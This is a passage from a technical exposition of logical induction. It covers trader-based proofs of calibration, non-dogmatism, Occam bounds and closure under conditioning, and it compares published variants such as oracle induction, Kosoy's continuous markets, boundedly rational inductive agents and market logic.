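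A finite list of traders can provide the same kind of calibration. In one example, the prices from $0 to $1 are divided into ten bands, with weightings that change continuously at the edges. Each band has one trader that buys and one that sells, and each trader starts with $1 and reinvests its profits. Each day the market prices one new sentence, which settles before the next day, and the market's total slack is at most $1.

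The market maker prices the sentence against the sum of all 20 traders. Since the other 19 can lose at most $19, no trader can gain more than $20. With ε = 0.05, the bound for reinvested profits becomes

0.05 + ln(21) / (0.05 · W).

Once the sentences in a band have a total weight of about 1,200, their average price is within 10 cents of the proportion that are true. The market maker only has to find one price each day, so it can use the fast halving method instead of searching a grid.

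These 20 traders ensure only calibration within the ten bands. If every tenth sentence is true and the rest are false, a constant price of 10 cents is perfectly calibrated, and none of the traders can make an unlimited profit from it. A logical inductor's prices would instead approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones.

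## Open-mindedness about unproved sentences, and conditional probabilities

The statistical guarantees concern sentences that the theory eventually proves or refutes, but it leaves some sentences undecided. For example, Peano arithmetic, if everything it proves is true, neither proves nor refutes the sentence that expresses its own consistency. The logical induction criterion keeps the price of such a sentence from converging to 0 or 1. By Theorem 4.6.2 of Garrabrant and colleagues (non-dogmatism), the limiting price P_∞(φ) is below 1 unless the theory proves φ, and above 0 unless the theory refutes φ.

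The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to avoid assigning probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic doesn't settle. A Bayesian reasoner can never move a probability away from 0, so a single lapse is permanent. A logical inductor can recover, so it may break the rule on any finite number of days.

### A trader that buys at every halving

To prove non-dogmatism, suppose the price of φ tends to 0 although the theory doesn't refute φ. A trader starts with $1 and buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The total cost stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the trader never spends its whole dollar. Some plausible world always makes φ true, and in that world the trader's shares are worth $10 after ten purchases. As the price tends to 0, the number of shares grows without limit,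 so the trader exploits the market. A similar trader that sells φ keeps the price from tending to 1.

To keep its orders continuous, the trader begins to buy the jth share at a price of 2^(-j) and completes the purchase by 2^(-(j+1)).

These shares never have to pay out, because the definition of exploitation uses the value of a trader's holdings in every plausible world. If only payouts on proved sentences counted, the market would be a prediction market for provability, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out. The prices of an undecided sentence and its negation could then both tend to 0.

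The trader does have to remember what it has bought. Suppose a market prices only an undecided sentence φ and sentences built from it, coherently every day. The price of φ is 2^(-j) for 2^(j²) days: 1/2 for 2 days, 1/4 for 16 days, 1/8 for 512 days, and so on. Now consider a trader whose order is a fixed formula in today's price v. Close to 0, any formula that the rules allow either equals zero or keeps the same sign and has a size of at least c · v^m, for some constants c and m. In the first case, the trader eventually stops trading. In the second, if it buys, it spends at least

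c · 2^(j² − (m+1)j)

dollars in the jth block, and it loses all of this if φ is false. If it sells, its losses are unlimited if φ is true. So no such trader exploits the market, although the price tends to 0. A trader that knows the date can exploit it by buying one share at the start of each block.

### Whole theories and simple sentences

Non-dogmatism applies to individual sentences, so it doesn't guarantee positive probability for a theory with infinitely many axioms. Suppose a market's own theory contains no axioms about sets, and the market gives each axiom of ZFC, standard set theory, an independent probability of 50%. Each price is reasonable, but the probability that the first n axioms are all true is 2^(-n), so ZFC as a whole gets probability 0.

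Uniform non-dogmatism (Theorem 4.6.3) rules this out. If a computer can enumerate a list of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, then their limiting prices all exceed some ε > 0. Applied to the sentences "the first n axioms of ZFC are all true", the theorem gives ZFC a positive probability if ZFC is consistent.

The proof uses a family of traders. Member m buys shares of sentences on the list that cost less than 1/(m+1), up to m + 1 shares in total, so it never spends more than $1. For example, member 9 buys up to ten shares at less than 10 cents each. If the limiting prices had no positive lower bound, every member would eventually buy all its shares. The whole list is consistent, so all these shares pay out in some plausible world, where member m gains at least m dollars.

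Each member's gain is finite, so the proof combines members 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on into one trader. The jth of these is member j · 2^j with weight 2^(-j), so it can contribute j dollars. Together they can lose at most $1. The combined trader can therefore gain more than j − 1 dollars for every j, so it exploits the market.

The Occam bounds (Theorem 4.6.4) extend this protection to all sentences at once. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, in a programming language where no program is the beginning of another. There is a constant C > 0 such that

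If the theory doesn't refute φ, then P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(-κ(φ)), and if the theory doesn't prove φ, then P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(-κ(φ)).

Here, member m buys up to m + 1 shares of each sentence φ that costs less than 2^(-κ(φ))/(m+1), so it spends at most 2^(-κ(φ)) dollars on φ. In a language of this kind, these amounts add up to at most $1 over all sentences.

No program can compute κ, but the trader can run all programs side by side, a few more steps each day, and use the length of the shortest one it has found so far that outputs φ. This estimate is never below κ, so the trader may buy too late, but it never overspends.

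### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor weights every program that could have produced the bits seen so far, halving the weight for each additional bit of length. It predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error, but no computer can calculate its predictions exactly.

The universal semimeasure M(σ) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string σ. Comparing it with a logical inductor requires adding symbols b_1, b_2, … to the language that the theory's axioms don't mention. Let P_∞(σ) be the limiting price of the sentence "the b's begin with σ". Theorem 4.6.5 states that there is a constant C > 0 such that P_∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ) for every σ.

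The previous traders don't prove this, because the strings exclude one another. If the bits begin with 00, every share of 01 is worthless. Member m of the new family has a single budget of $1 and buys shares of σ when they cost less than M(σ)/(2(m+1)), using an estimate of M(σ) that rises towards the true value. Averaged over possible sequences of bits with weights M, its shares are worth at least 2(m+1) times what it paid. If the theorem failed, the trader would keep finding cheap shares until this average reached m + 1 dollars, which happens by the time it has spent 50 cents. Some sequence of bits makes the shares worth at least their average, so the trader's gain there is at least m dollars.

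The reverse inequality fails for every constant (Theorem 4.6.6). Suppose every program has a bit that must be 1 if the program outputs 1, must be 0 if it outputs 0, and is otherwise free. A computer can list these requirements by running the programs, and they are consistent, so uniform non-dogmatism gives the whole list a positive probability.

The universal semimeasure gives the list probability 0. Suppose it gave the list probability r > 0. Then a program could start from finitely many initial strings whose extensions include all the suitable sequences and whose total weight is at most 6r/5. For each later bit, it could wait until it had found continuations with weight at least 4r/5, then choose the value that has most of that weight. If that value were wrong, unsuitable sequences would have weight at least 2r/5, leaving at most 4r/5 for the suitable ones. But the suitable sequences have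 total weight r, so the program would always be right. It would then separate the programs that output 1 from those that output 0, which no program can do.

### What weaker traders keep

| Guarantee | What the trader trades | What it remembers | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dogmatism | One sentence | Its purchases at each price level | Nothing else |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | The sentences on one list | The total number of shares bought | The next sentence on the list |
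| Occam bounds | All sentences | The number of shares bought of each | Short programs that output them |
| Domination of the universal semimeasure | All finite strings of bits | The money it has spent | Lower estimates of M |

None of these traders reads the list of proved sentences or waits for a share to settle. Long settlement delays therefore do not weaken the guarantees in this section, although they do weaken the statistical guarantees.

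These guarantees also hold in markets that withstand only quadratic-time traders. They concern only the limit, so the estimates of κ and M can improve as slowly as necessary.

A cap on how steeply orders react to prices only delays a trader that buys a share each time the price halves, even though this trader needs a steeper order for each new share. If the cap is one share per dollar, the trader can spread the purchase of its jth share over 2^(j+1) days, because a price that tends to 0 stays low for long enough.

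With a finite list of traders, the guarantees depend on which traders are on it. A market that withstands the single combined trader for the Occam bounds satisfies the lower bound for every unrefuted sentence. But a finite list of fixed predictors isn't enough to keep prices above a fixed fraction of M. Suppose each of N traders relies on one computable predictor and buys a string when it costs less than 1/N of the probability that its predictor gives. If the market prices every string at the average of the N predictions, no trader ever buys. Consider the sequence built by always choosing the next bit that is less likely under this average. The price of its first n bits is at most 2^(-n). But some program of a fixed length c outputs the sequence, so M is at least 2^(-c) for all its initial strings. The price therefore falls below every fixed fraction of M.

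### How pricing slack lowers the floor

Suppose the trader that buys at every halving is trader k on budget b, and the firm includes it before its first purchase. If the price on a late day n is 2^(-(j+1)) or less, the trader has bought j shares for less than $1, and in a world where φ is true it has gained more than j − 1 dollars. The cap on its gains is G = 2^(k+b) · (E_n + 2), which implies

price of φ > 2^(-(G+3)).

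If the total slack is finite, G is bounded, so the floor is positive, though it can be extremely low. For the tenth trader with a budget of $1, the original slack gives a floor of 2^(-6,147), or about 10^(-1850).

Another trader in the same place on the list would give a much higher floor. It starts buying shares of φ when the price falls below 1/6,146 of a dollar, and holds 6,146 of them by the time the price has fallen to half that. It could then gain at least $6,145, which exceeds its cap of $6,144, so the price stays above 1/12,292. But this trader works only if its cap is no more than $6,144, whereas the trader that buys at every halving gives a positive floor for any finite cap.

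If the total slack is infinite, the price of an undecided sentence can tend to 0. The earlier construction that made prices swing also shows this if its extra order sells e_n shares of φ every day and never buys. The firm's daily losses of at least e_n · P_n(φ) dollars in worlds where φ is false then can't exceed $2 in total, so

e_1 · P_1(φ) + e_2 · P_2(φ) + … ≤ 2.

With a slack of one millionth of a dollar a day, the prices over all days add up to at most $2 million, so they tend to 0. With a slack of 1/n, the price comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. The adjustments that make the prices computable raise the bound only from 2 to 6.

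**Rounding small prices to zero** can also break non-dogmatism, even if the prices come from a true logical inductor. Suppose a market rounds every price below 1 cent down to $0. Seven symbols that the theory doesn't constrain have 128 combinations of truth values. The limiting prices of these combinations add up to $1, so at least one is below 0.8 cents. From some day on, the market posts $0 for that combination, although the theory doesn't refute it, and a trader can take a free share each day. A threshold of one trillionth of a dollar fails the same way with 40 symbols.

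If the threshold itself shrinks to 0, the limiting prices don't change, so all four guarantees hold.

### Conditional prices

In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues give a practical reason for non-dogmatism, which is that conditioning on a sentence whose price is 0 can cause problems. The conditional price of φ given ψ is

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ),

with a maximum of 1. The maximum is necessary because the market may not yet have learned how "and" works. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%. If ψ costs nothing, the definition sets the conditional price to 1.

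These conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added (Theorem 4.7.2, closure under conditioning). The condition can also grow, so that the prices on day n are conditional on the first n sentences of a list computable in polynomial time. One can therefore start with a logical inductor for an empty theory and obtain one for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on the axioms one at a time. Solomonoff's predictor can't be used this way because its probability for the first n axioms tends to 0, so the conditional probabilities may be badly behaved.

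The proof translates each trader in the conditional market into a trader in the original one. Suppose ψ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10 cents, so the price of φ conditional on ψ is 25 cents. When a trader in the conditional market buys one share of φ, the translated trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 10 cents and sells a quarter of a share of ψ for 10 cents.

| World | Trader's gain in the conditional market | Copy's gain in the original market |
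|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ true | $0.75 | $1 − $0.25 = $0.75 |
| φ false, ψ true | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| ψ false | Not plausible | $0 |

In general, the number of shares of ψ that the copy sells equals the ratio of the two prices. The copy also replaces every price in the original trader's formulas with the corresponding conditional price. If the ratio exceeds 1, the copy has to stop buying, and the very steep orders described earlier limit the total cost of stopping to at most $1.

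If the condition grows, a world may satisfy the first ten sentences but violate the eleventh. The copy's later trades are then worth nothing in that world. Its net worth there stays where it was when the world was still plausible for the original trader, so its losses remain bounded.

The copy's formulas can only divide by a price that stays above some fixed ε > 0. Uniform non-dogmatism provides such a floor for the limiting prices of the growing condition, but the copy divides by today's price. Preemptive learning, another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, provides a floor for today's price on all but finitely many days. If the later prices of the nth sentence always reach some level, its price on day n eventually stays above any lower level. The remaining low prices can be raised, because changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor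 (Theorem 4.6.1). The proof replaces the changed prices in a trader's formulas with the old ones, so that its orders stay the same.

If the condition contradicts the theory, the result still holds trivially, because eventually no world is plausible and so no trader's gains can grow without limit.

For a fixed condition, the translation makes a trader's orders longer by a constant factor, so closure under conditioning also holds for quadratic-time traders. A growing condition is harder, because each price then refers to a sentence with up to n parts, and an order with n² price references can take n³ steps to write out. If traders may use only piecewise-linear functions of the prices, the translation fails even for a fixed condition, because the translated trader can't divide one price by another.

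### How division magnifies errors

A small price for ψ doesn't magnify the effect of slack on a trader's gains. A trader in the conditional market gains within $1 of what its copy gains, so it can gain at most $1 more than the cap on its copy's gains.

Posted-price errors, on the other hand, can become much larger. Suppose ψ costs 0.001 and "φ and ψ" costs 0.0005, so the conditional price is 0.5. If each price may be wrong by 0.0001, the conditional price can be anything from 0.0004/0.0011 to 0.0006/0.0009, or from about 0.36 to 0.67. In general, if the price of ψ is q, the conditional price is r and each price has an error of at most η < q, the conditional price changes by at most

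η · (1 + r) / (q − η).

To keep the error in the example below 0.01, both prices must be accurate to within about 0.0000066.

If the price of the condition stays above some ε > 0, the error in the conditional probability tends to 0 whenever the error in the posted prices does. By uniform non-dogmatism, this applies to any fixed, computably enumerable list of conditions that is consistent with the theory.

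Predicting a sequence of bits is harder, because the condition changes with every observation. After 20 fair coin tosses, the price of the observed string should be about one millionth of a dollar. Predicting the next toss to within one percentage point then requires prices accurate to about 6 billionths of a dollar, and each further toss halves the allowed error. For a sequence that a program can generate, M never falls below a fixed positive number. By Theorem 4.6.5, the limiting price of the observed string then also stays above a fixed positive number, so the required precision stops increasing.

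Rounding can make conditional prices meaningless. If a market rounds to the nearest cent and posts $0 for a condition that should cost 0.1 cents, every sentence has a conditional price of $1. A trader in the conditional market can then sell one share each of φ and "not φ" every day for $2 and owe only $1.

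## What existing variants keep and lose

Several published variants of logical induction change the traders, the way the market sets its prices, or the definition of exploitation. Most come with a proof that no trader in some class exploits the market, but few come with proofs of the individual guarantees, so readers have to check separately which of the original traders still belong to the class.

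### A Python implementation

The variant closest to the original is a Python program that runs the algorithm on small examples. It finds prices by the same brute-force search and with the same slack, which is 50 cents at the first update and halves with each later update.

The Python program differs in its traders. Its user must supply a new trader at each update, because listing all programs would make even small tests impractical. The worked example has three sentences, two updates, and a single trader that buys a sentence when its price is below 80 cents.

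After a finite run, the only guarantee is a cap on each trader's gains so far. If the example ran forever with its one trader, the price would end up at about 80 cents or more, even for a sentence that the theory refutes. The program has to keep the trader's possible gains tiny, so it can't leave the price much lower, and no trader on the list ever sells. To get a logical inductor's guarantees, the user would eventually have to supply every polynomial-time trader.

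The program is also slow, both because of the search and because its budgeter copies each trader's formula a number of times that grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

### Bounded oracle induction

Bounded oracle induction replaces the search for prices with a reflective oracle. Such an oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", even if the program consults the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids contradictions like the one χ creates for traders that jump. In the bounded version, the programs have a time limit.

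The market predicts a sequence of bits. On day t, its price for each string is the probability that a randomized program outputs that string. The program usually draws a trader at random, with probabilities similar to the weights in the trading firm. The trader outputs a constraint, such as "the third bit is 1", and the program then draws a string from the market's own distribution, conditional on that constraint. The prices therefore depend on themselves, and the oracle supplies consistent values.

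Each constraint acts as a bet of $1. If "the third bit is 1" costs 25 cents, the trader buys four shares and either gains $3 or loses $1. A trader can also choose its constraint at random, which spreads the dollar over many strings. If it puts T(x) dollars on a string x with price P(x), and x turns out to be true, it gains

T(x)/P(x) − 1

dollars. A trader can therefore lose at most $1 a day.

The slack is small because the market's distribution is almost the same as the combined trader's. With probability δ = 2^(-(t+3)), the program ignores the traders and outputs a uniformly random string. Apart from small approximation errors, P(x) is at least (1 − δ) · T(x), so the combined trader can gain at most 1/(1 − δ) − 1 dollars, which is about 7 cents on day 1 and 3 cents on day 2. *Oracle Induction Proofs* accounts for these errors and shows that the gain never exceeds 2^(-t), the slack of the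 original algorithm.

The same proofs show that a trader on budget b loses at most b + 1/4 dollars, so the budgeted traders together can cost the combined trader at most $2.25. A trader with weight 2^(-k) on budget b can therefore gain at most 3.25 · 2^(k+b) dollars, compared with 3 · 2^(k+b) in the original, so no trader that stays within the time limit exploits the market.

The oracle has to be stronger than the traders. If traders have about t² steps on day t and the market predicts 2t bits, the oracle must answer questions about programs that run for about t⁵ steps. On day 20, finding a single probability by repeated halving takes 93 questions to the oracle.

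### Two conjectures about oracle induction

A trader from the original proofs carries over to oracle induction if it meets two extra conditions. It must be able to calculate its orders in the time allowed, whereas an original trader only has to write the formulas for them. It must also never lose more than $1 on a day's trades, even if every share it buys turns out worthless and every share it sells pays out.

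Almost all the original traders reportedly meet these conditions. The exceptions are the conditioning trader and the trader for affine unbiasedness from feedback, which extends unbiasedness from feedback to combinations of sentences. The first conjecture is that suitable replacements exist for both, in which case oracle induction reportedly keeps all the good properties of logical induction. The second conjecture is that neither criterion implies the other: some oracle inductor can be exploited by an ordinary polynomial-time trader, and some logical inductor can be exploited by a polynomial-time oracle trader.

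*Oracle Induction Proofs* covers neither conjecture, but short arguments seem to settle both.

The feedback trader breaks the $1 limit because it reinvests its profits, so its orders grow with its wealth V. Suppose it divides every order by M, the highest wealth that the original trader has reached so far. Since V/M is at most 1, the new trader never buys more than ε shares at once, and an ε of at most 1/2 keeps it within the limit. In a round without a new record, its gain equals the change in V/M. In a round with a new record, V/M rises to 1, and the gain exceeds this rise by M_new/M_old − 1, which is at least ln(M_new/M_old). Adding up all rounds gives

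total gain ≥ ln M + V/M − 1.

The new trader never loses more than $1 in total, and its gain has no upper limit if the original trader's wealth has none.

For conditioning, suppose a trader buys T shares of φ at the conditional price r. Its copy buys T shares of "φ and ψ" and sells T · r shares of ψ. If the first shares turn out worthless and ψ pays out, the copy loses

T · r · P(ψ) + T · r · (1 − P(ψ)) = T · r,

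which is exactly what the original trader can lose. To copy a sale of φ, the new trader treats it as a purchase of "not φ". This works because an oracle inductor's prices obey the laws of probability every day. For the same reason, the price ratio never exceeds 1, so the copy doesn't need the very steep orders described earlier. The uniformly random strings also give every satisfiable ψ a known minimum price each day, so the copy can safely divide by it.

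The first half of the second conjecture follows from these random strings. Suppose the deductive process reveals on day 1 that the first bit is 1. On each day t, the market still gives at least 2^(-(t+4)) to strings that start with 0, so "the first bit is 1" always costs slightly less than $1. An ordinary trader can buy 2^t shares of it that day and gain at least a sixteenth of a dollar without risk. An oracle trader can't, because it has only $1 a day to spend. The oracle inductor therefore fails the original criterion, although this error in its prices shrinks to zero.

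The other half depends on what an oracle trader may ask. If it can ask whether a logical inductor's price for χ_n is above 50 cents, it can switch abruptly between buying and selling, which ordinary traders cannot do. Suppose the deductive process settles each χ_n the next day, and the market maker uses its slack to avoid a price of exactly 50 cents. The oracle trader then gains more than $1 on every bet and never has more than $1 at risk.

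### Markets over other kinds of worlds

Vanessa Kosoy extended the construction from truth assignments to any compact space of possible worlds, such as the space of infinite sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. The market's prices on each day are a probability distribution over this space. A shrinking sequence of closed sets replaces the deductive process, with each set containing the worlds that are still possible.

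Traders buy payoffs that vary continuously from world to world. If each world is a real number x, a trader therefore can't buy a share that pays $1 if x is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise. It can only buy a smoothed version, such as one whose payoff rises from $0 to $1 as x goes from 0.5 to 0.51. Orders must depend continuously on today's prices, but they can depend on earlier prices in any way.

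Kosoy proves that for any countable list of traders, some sequence of prices prevents all of them from exploiting the market. The prices are exact fixed points, so the slack is zero. They give probability 1 to the set of worlds still possible, so they reflect each observation on the day it arrives, and they are coherent every day.

The proof doesn't cover any other guarantees. But if the list includes convergence traders for a suitable countable set of payoffs, the prices of all continuous payoffs converge, because each one is close to some payoff in the set.

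Kosoy's construction deliberately ignores computation, so its prices may not be computable. Guarantees about a market's own prices don't carry over as they stand, because they need a theory that can describe how the market computes those prices.

*What Are Universal Inductors Again* describes a computable special case in which the worlds are infinite strings of bits. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that never receives any evidence about the bits. Convergence, coherence and non-dogmatism still constrain its prices, but guarantees that rely on feedback about the bits never apply.

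*Counterfactual Induction Algorithm Sketch Fixpoint Proof* covers another variant, whose prices must obey four axioms. Its theorem states that some such prices give the combined trader no gain in any relevant world, and a brute-force search can find prices that come within any ε of this. The theorem corresponds to the market maker's part of the original proof.

### Agents that test promises

The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues has no market for sentences. Besides testing hypotheses that recommend options and promise rewards, their agent estimates its own reward in each round. The criterion for a boundedly rational inductive agent has two parts:

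- The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it and found that it breaks its promises. On those occasions, the total of reward minus promise over the tests must tend to minus infinity.

The agent can meet this criterion by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and can't bid more than its balance. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised in its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n · i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound, so even one that has lost everything will eventually get another test.

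These allowances play a similar role to pricing slack, but their total over all rounds is infinite. In the example, they add up to about 24 over the first million rounds, where the largest possible reward in a round is 1. Slack with an infinite total would break the proof for logical inductors, but it does no harm here because the criterion only limits the average overestimate, which is at most about 24 millionths after a million rounds.

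The agent also takes much less computation than a market, since an auction doesn't need a fixed point. If its hypotheses take time proportional to g(t), the agent takes longer only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

| Guarantee for logical inductors | Counterpart for these agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provability induction | If some option provably pays at least L_t, and a hypothesis can identify it quickly, the average reward is at least the average of L_t | Proved |
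| Learning pseudorandom frequencies | If an option's payoffs are unpredictable with means μ_t, the average reward is at least the average of μ_t | Proved |
| Paradox resistance | If one option pays 1/2 and the other pays 1 only if the agent doesn't choose it, the agent takes the first almost all the time | Proved |
| Limit coherence | None | Open question |

The first of these has a short proof. When a hypothesis promises L_t, the promise always holds, so the agent can estimate less than L_t only finitely often. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, its rewards must be at least as high as L_t on average. But the agent may still choose badly in rare rounds, such as those numbered by perfect squares, whereas provability induction covers every sufficiently late day.

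If two of these agents play a game against each other, their play can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This result has no counterpart for logical inductors. The theorem doesn't determine which pattern two given agents will reach.

Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that logical inductors with added randomness could be used to build their agents. Simply choosing the option with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor's prices fails, because the prices needn't be sensible for options the agent never takes.

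### Solomonoff's predictor with a reflective oracle

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a related predictor that has stronger statistical guarantees in a simpler setting, where it sees each bit before predicting the next. Its hypotheses are programs that can use a reflective oracle, and the predictor is itself one of these programs. A hypothesis can therefore refer to the predictor's forecasts, much as a trader can refer to market prices.

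This ability matters for patterns that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the ordinary universal semimeasure can fail to learn this pattern. They chose the odd bits based on the semimeasure's own predictions, and the probability it gave to the correct even bit was well below 1 infinitely often.

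Kusum's predictor learns the pattern. The proof compares it with a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. The predictor's total logarithmic loss can exceed this hypothesis's by at most a constant, so the probability the predictor assigns to the correct even bit must tend to 1.

The same method works for rules that only set limits, such as "the probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.4 after two zeros". If it takes K bits to describe the rule, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than ε is at most

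(K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²),

where C is a constant. If K + C is 20, for example, the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most 693. The guarantees for logical inductors come without such numbers.

Kusum also proves that the weighted bias of the forecasts converges to 0 on every sequence, for every computable weighting of the forecasts with infinite total weight. For logical inductors, recurring unbiasedness only guarantees that 0 is a limit point of the weighted bias, and convergence requires feedback. Kusum's predictor always has feedback because every bit settles immediately. The proof resembles the one for the feedback trader, but it uses a hypothesis that shifts each forecast slightly instead of a trader that reinvests its profits.

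The predictor predicts only bits it will observe, so guarantees about theorems and undecided sentences have no direct counterpart. It also needs an oracle that no program can fully replace, although some reflective oracles are computable in the limit.

### Weaker definitions of exploitation

The variants so far change the traders or the prices. Another proposal changes the definition of exploitation, because the original rules out some prices that seem perfect.

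*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* considers a market that posts the limiting prices P_∞ every day. These prices are coherent and give every theorem the value $1, yet a trader can exploit them. The trader uses the undecided sentences "the first m bits are σ", for all strings σ of m bits. For m = 20 there are about a million of them, and their prices add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than a millionth of a dollar. The trader goes through all such sentences, for longer and longer strings. Each day it sells its old shares at the price it paid and buys $1 worth of the next sentence. It never risks more than $1, but when it reaches the cheap sentence, it holds about a million shares, which are worth about a million dollars in some plausible world.

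This trader never makes any money. Its net worth in any one world is usually −$1, with occasional high values. The post therefore suggests two weaker definitions. The first counts a trader as an exploiter only if its gains are unbounded in a set of worlds with positive probability. The second requires its net worth to tend to infinity, not just to be unbounded.

A reply to the post sketches an argument that constant prices fail the second definition too. A trader looks for sentences φ_1, φ_2, … such that the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2^(-n) dollars. For each n, it spends 2^(-n) dollars on that conjunction, which buys at least one share. It spends at most $1 in total. If all the sentences are true, every share pays $1, so the trader's net worth tends to infinity. The reply leaves out the details that would make the orders continuous.

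Abram Demski has described unpublished work on a criterion called weak logical induction, with most of the proof due to Sam Eisenstat. Under this criterion, a trader has to actually make money to count as an exploiter, and some constant prices are acceptable. Demski reports that the change admits almost no new algorithms, because any algorithm whose prices meet the weak criterion for every deductive process also meets the original criterion for every deductive process.

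Demski gave this result from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. A later comment describes it differently, as an equivalence between the two criteria for computable inductors, but calls this a rough description. When a reader asked, Demski said no write-up existed. Nobody else can check the equivalence without an exact definition or a proof. If the sketched reply is correct, the weak criterion must also differ from the second definition above, which rules out all constant prices.

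The result is at least plausible for computable markets. The main example of newly acceptable prices is P_∞, which no program can compute accurately, because such a program would separate theorems from refutable sentences.

### Markets without classical logic

All these markets rely on classical logic, because a plausible world makes each sentence either true or false. Demski's "Market Logic" posts drop this assumption. Their market trades goods worth between $0 and $1, and logical connectives are contracts on those goods. *Market Logic II* defines two kinds of "or" and two kinds of "and". The table gives the value of each when good G costs 60 cents and good H costs 30 cents.

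| Contract | Payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Not G | $1 minus G | $0.40 |
| G or H, first kind | The more valuable of the two | $0.60 |
| G and H, first kind | The less valuable of the two | $0.30 |
| G or H, second kind | The sum of the two, up to $1 | $0.90 |
| G and H, second kind | The sum of the two minus $1, if positive | $0 |

With the first kind of "or", "G or not G" is worth only 60 cents here. It is always worth at least 50 cents, but is worth $1 only if G is worth $0 or $1. Limit coherence in the original sense therefore fails, because it requires every theorem, including "φ or not φ", to have the value 1. With the second kind, "G or not G" is always worth $1, but "G or G" can be worth more than G. If all goods are worth $0 or $1, both kinds agree with classical logic.

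A fixed-point theorem ensures that the market can set prices without risk to itself. The posts don't prove convergence or any of the statistical guarantees, and they leave open when a market would come to treat its goods classically.

*Market Logic II* also conjectures that these connectives can approximate any contract of the kind it considers. Taken literally, this is too strong. If every good is worth $0 or $1, so is every contract built from the connectives, and none of them approximates half a share of G. Contracts would also need to include fractions of other contracts, which traders can already buy. Even then, continuous connectives can't closely match a contract whose payoff jumps, such as a bet that pays $1 if G costs at least 7 cents and nothing otherwise.
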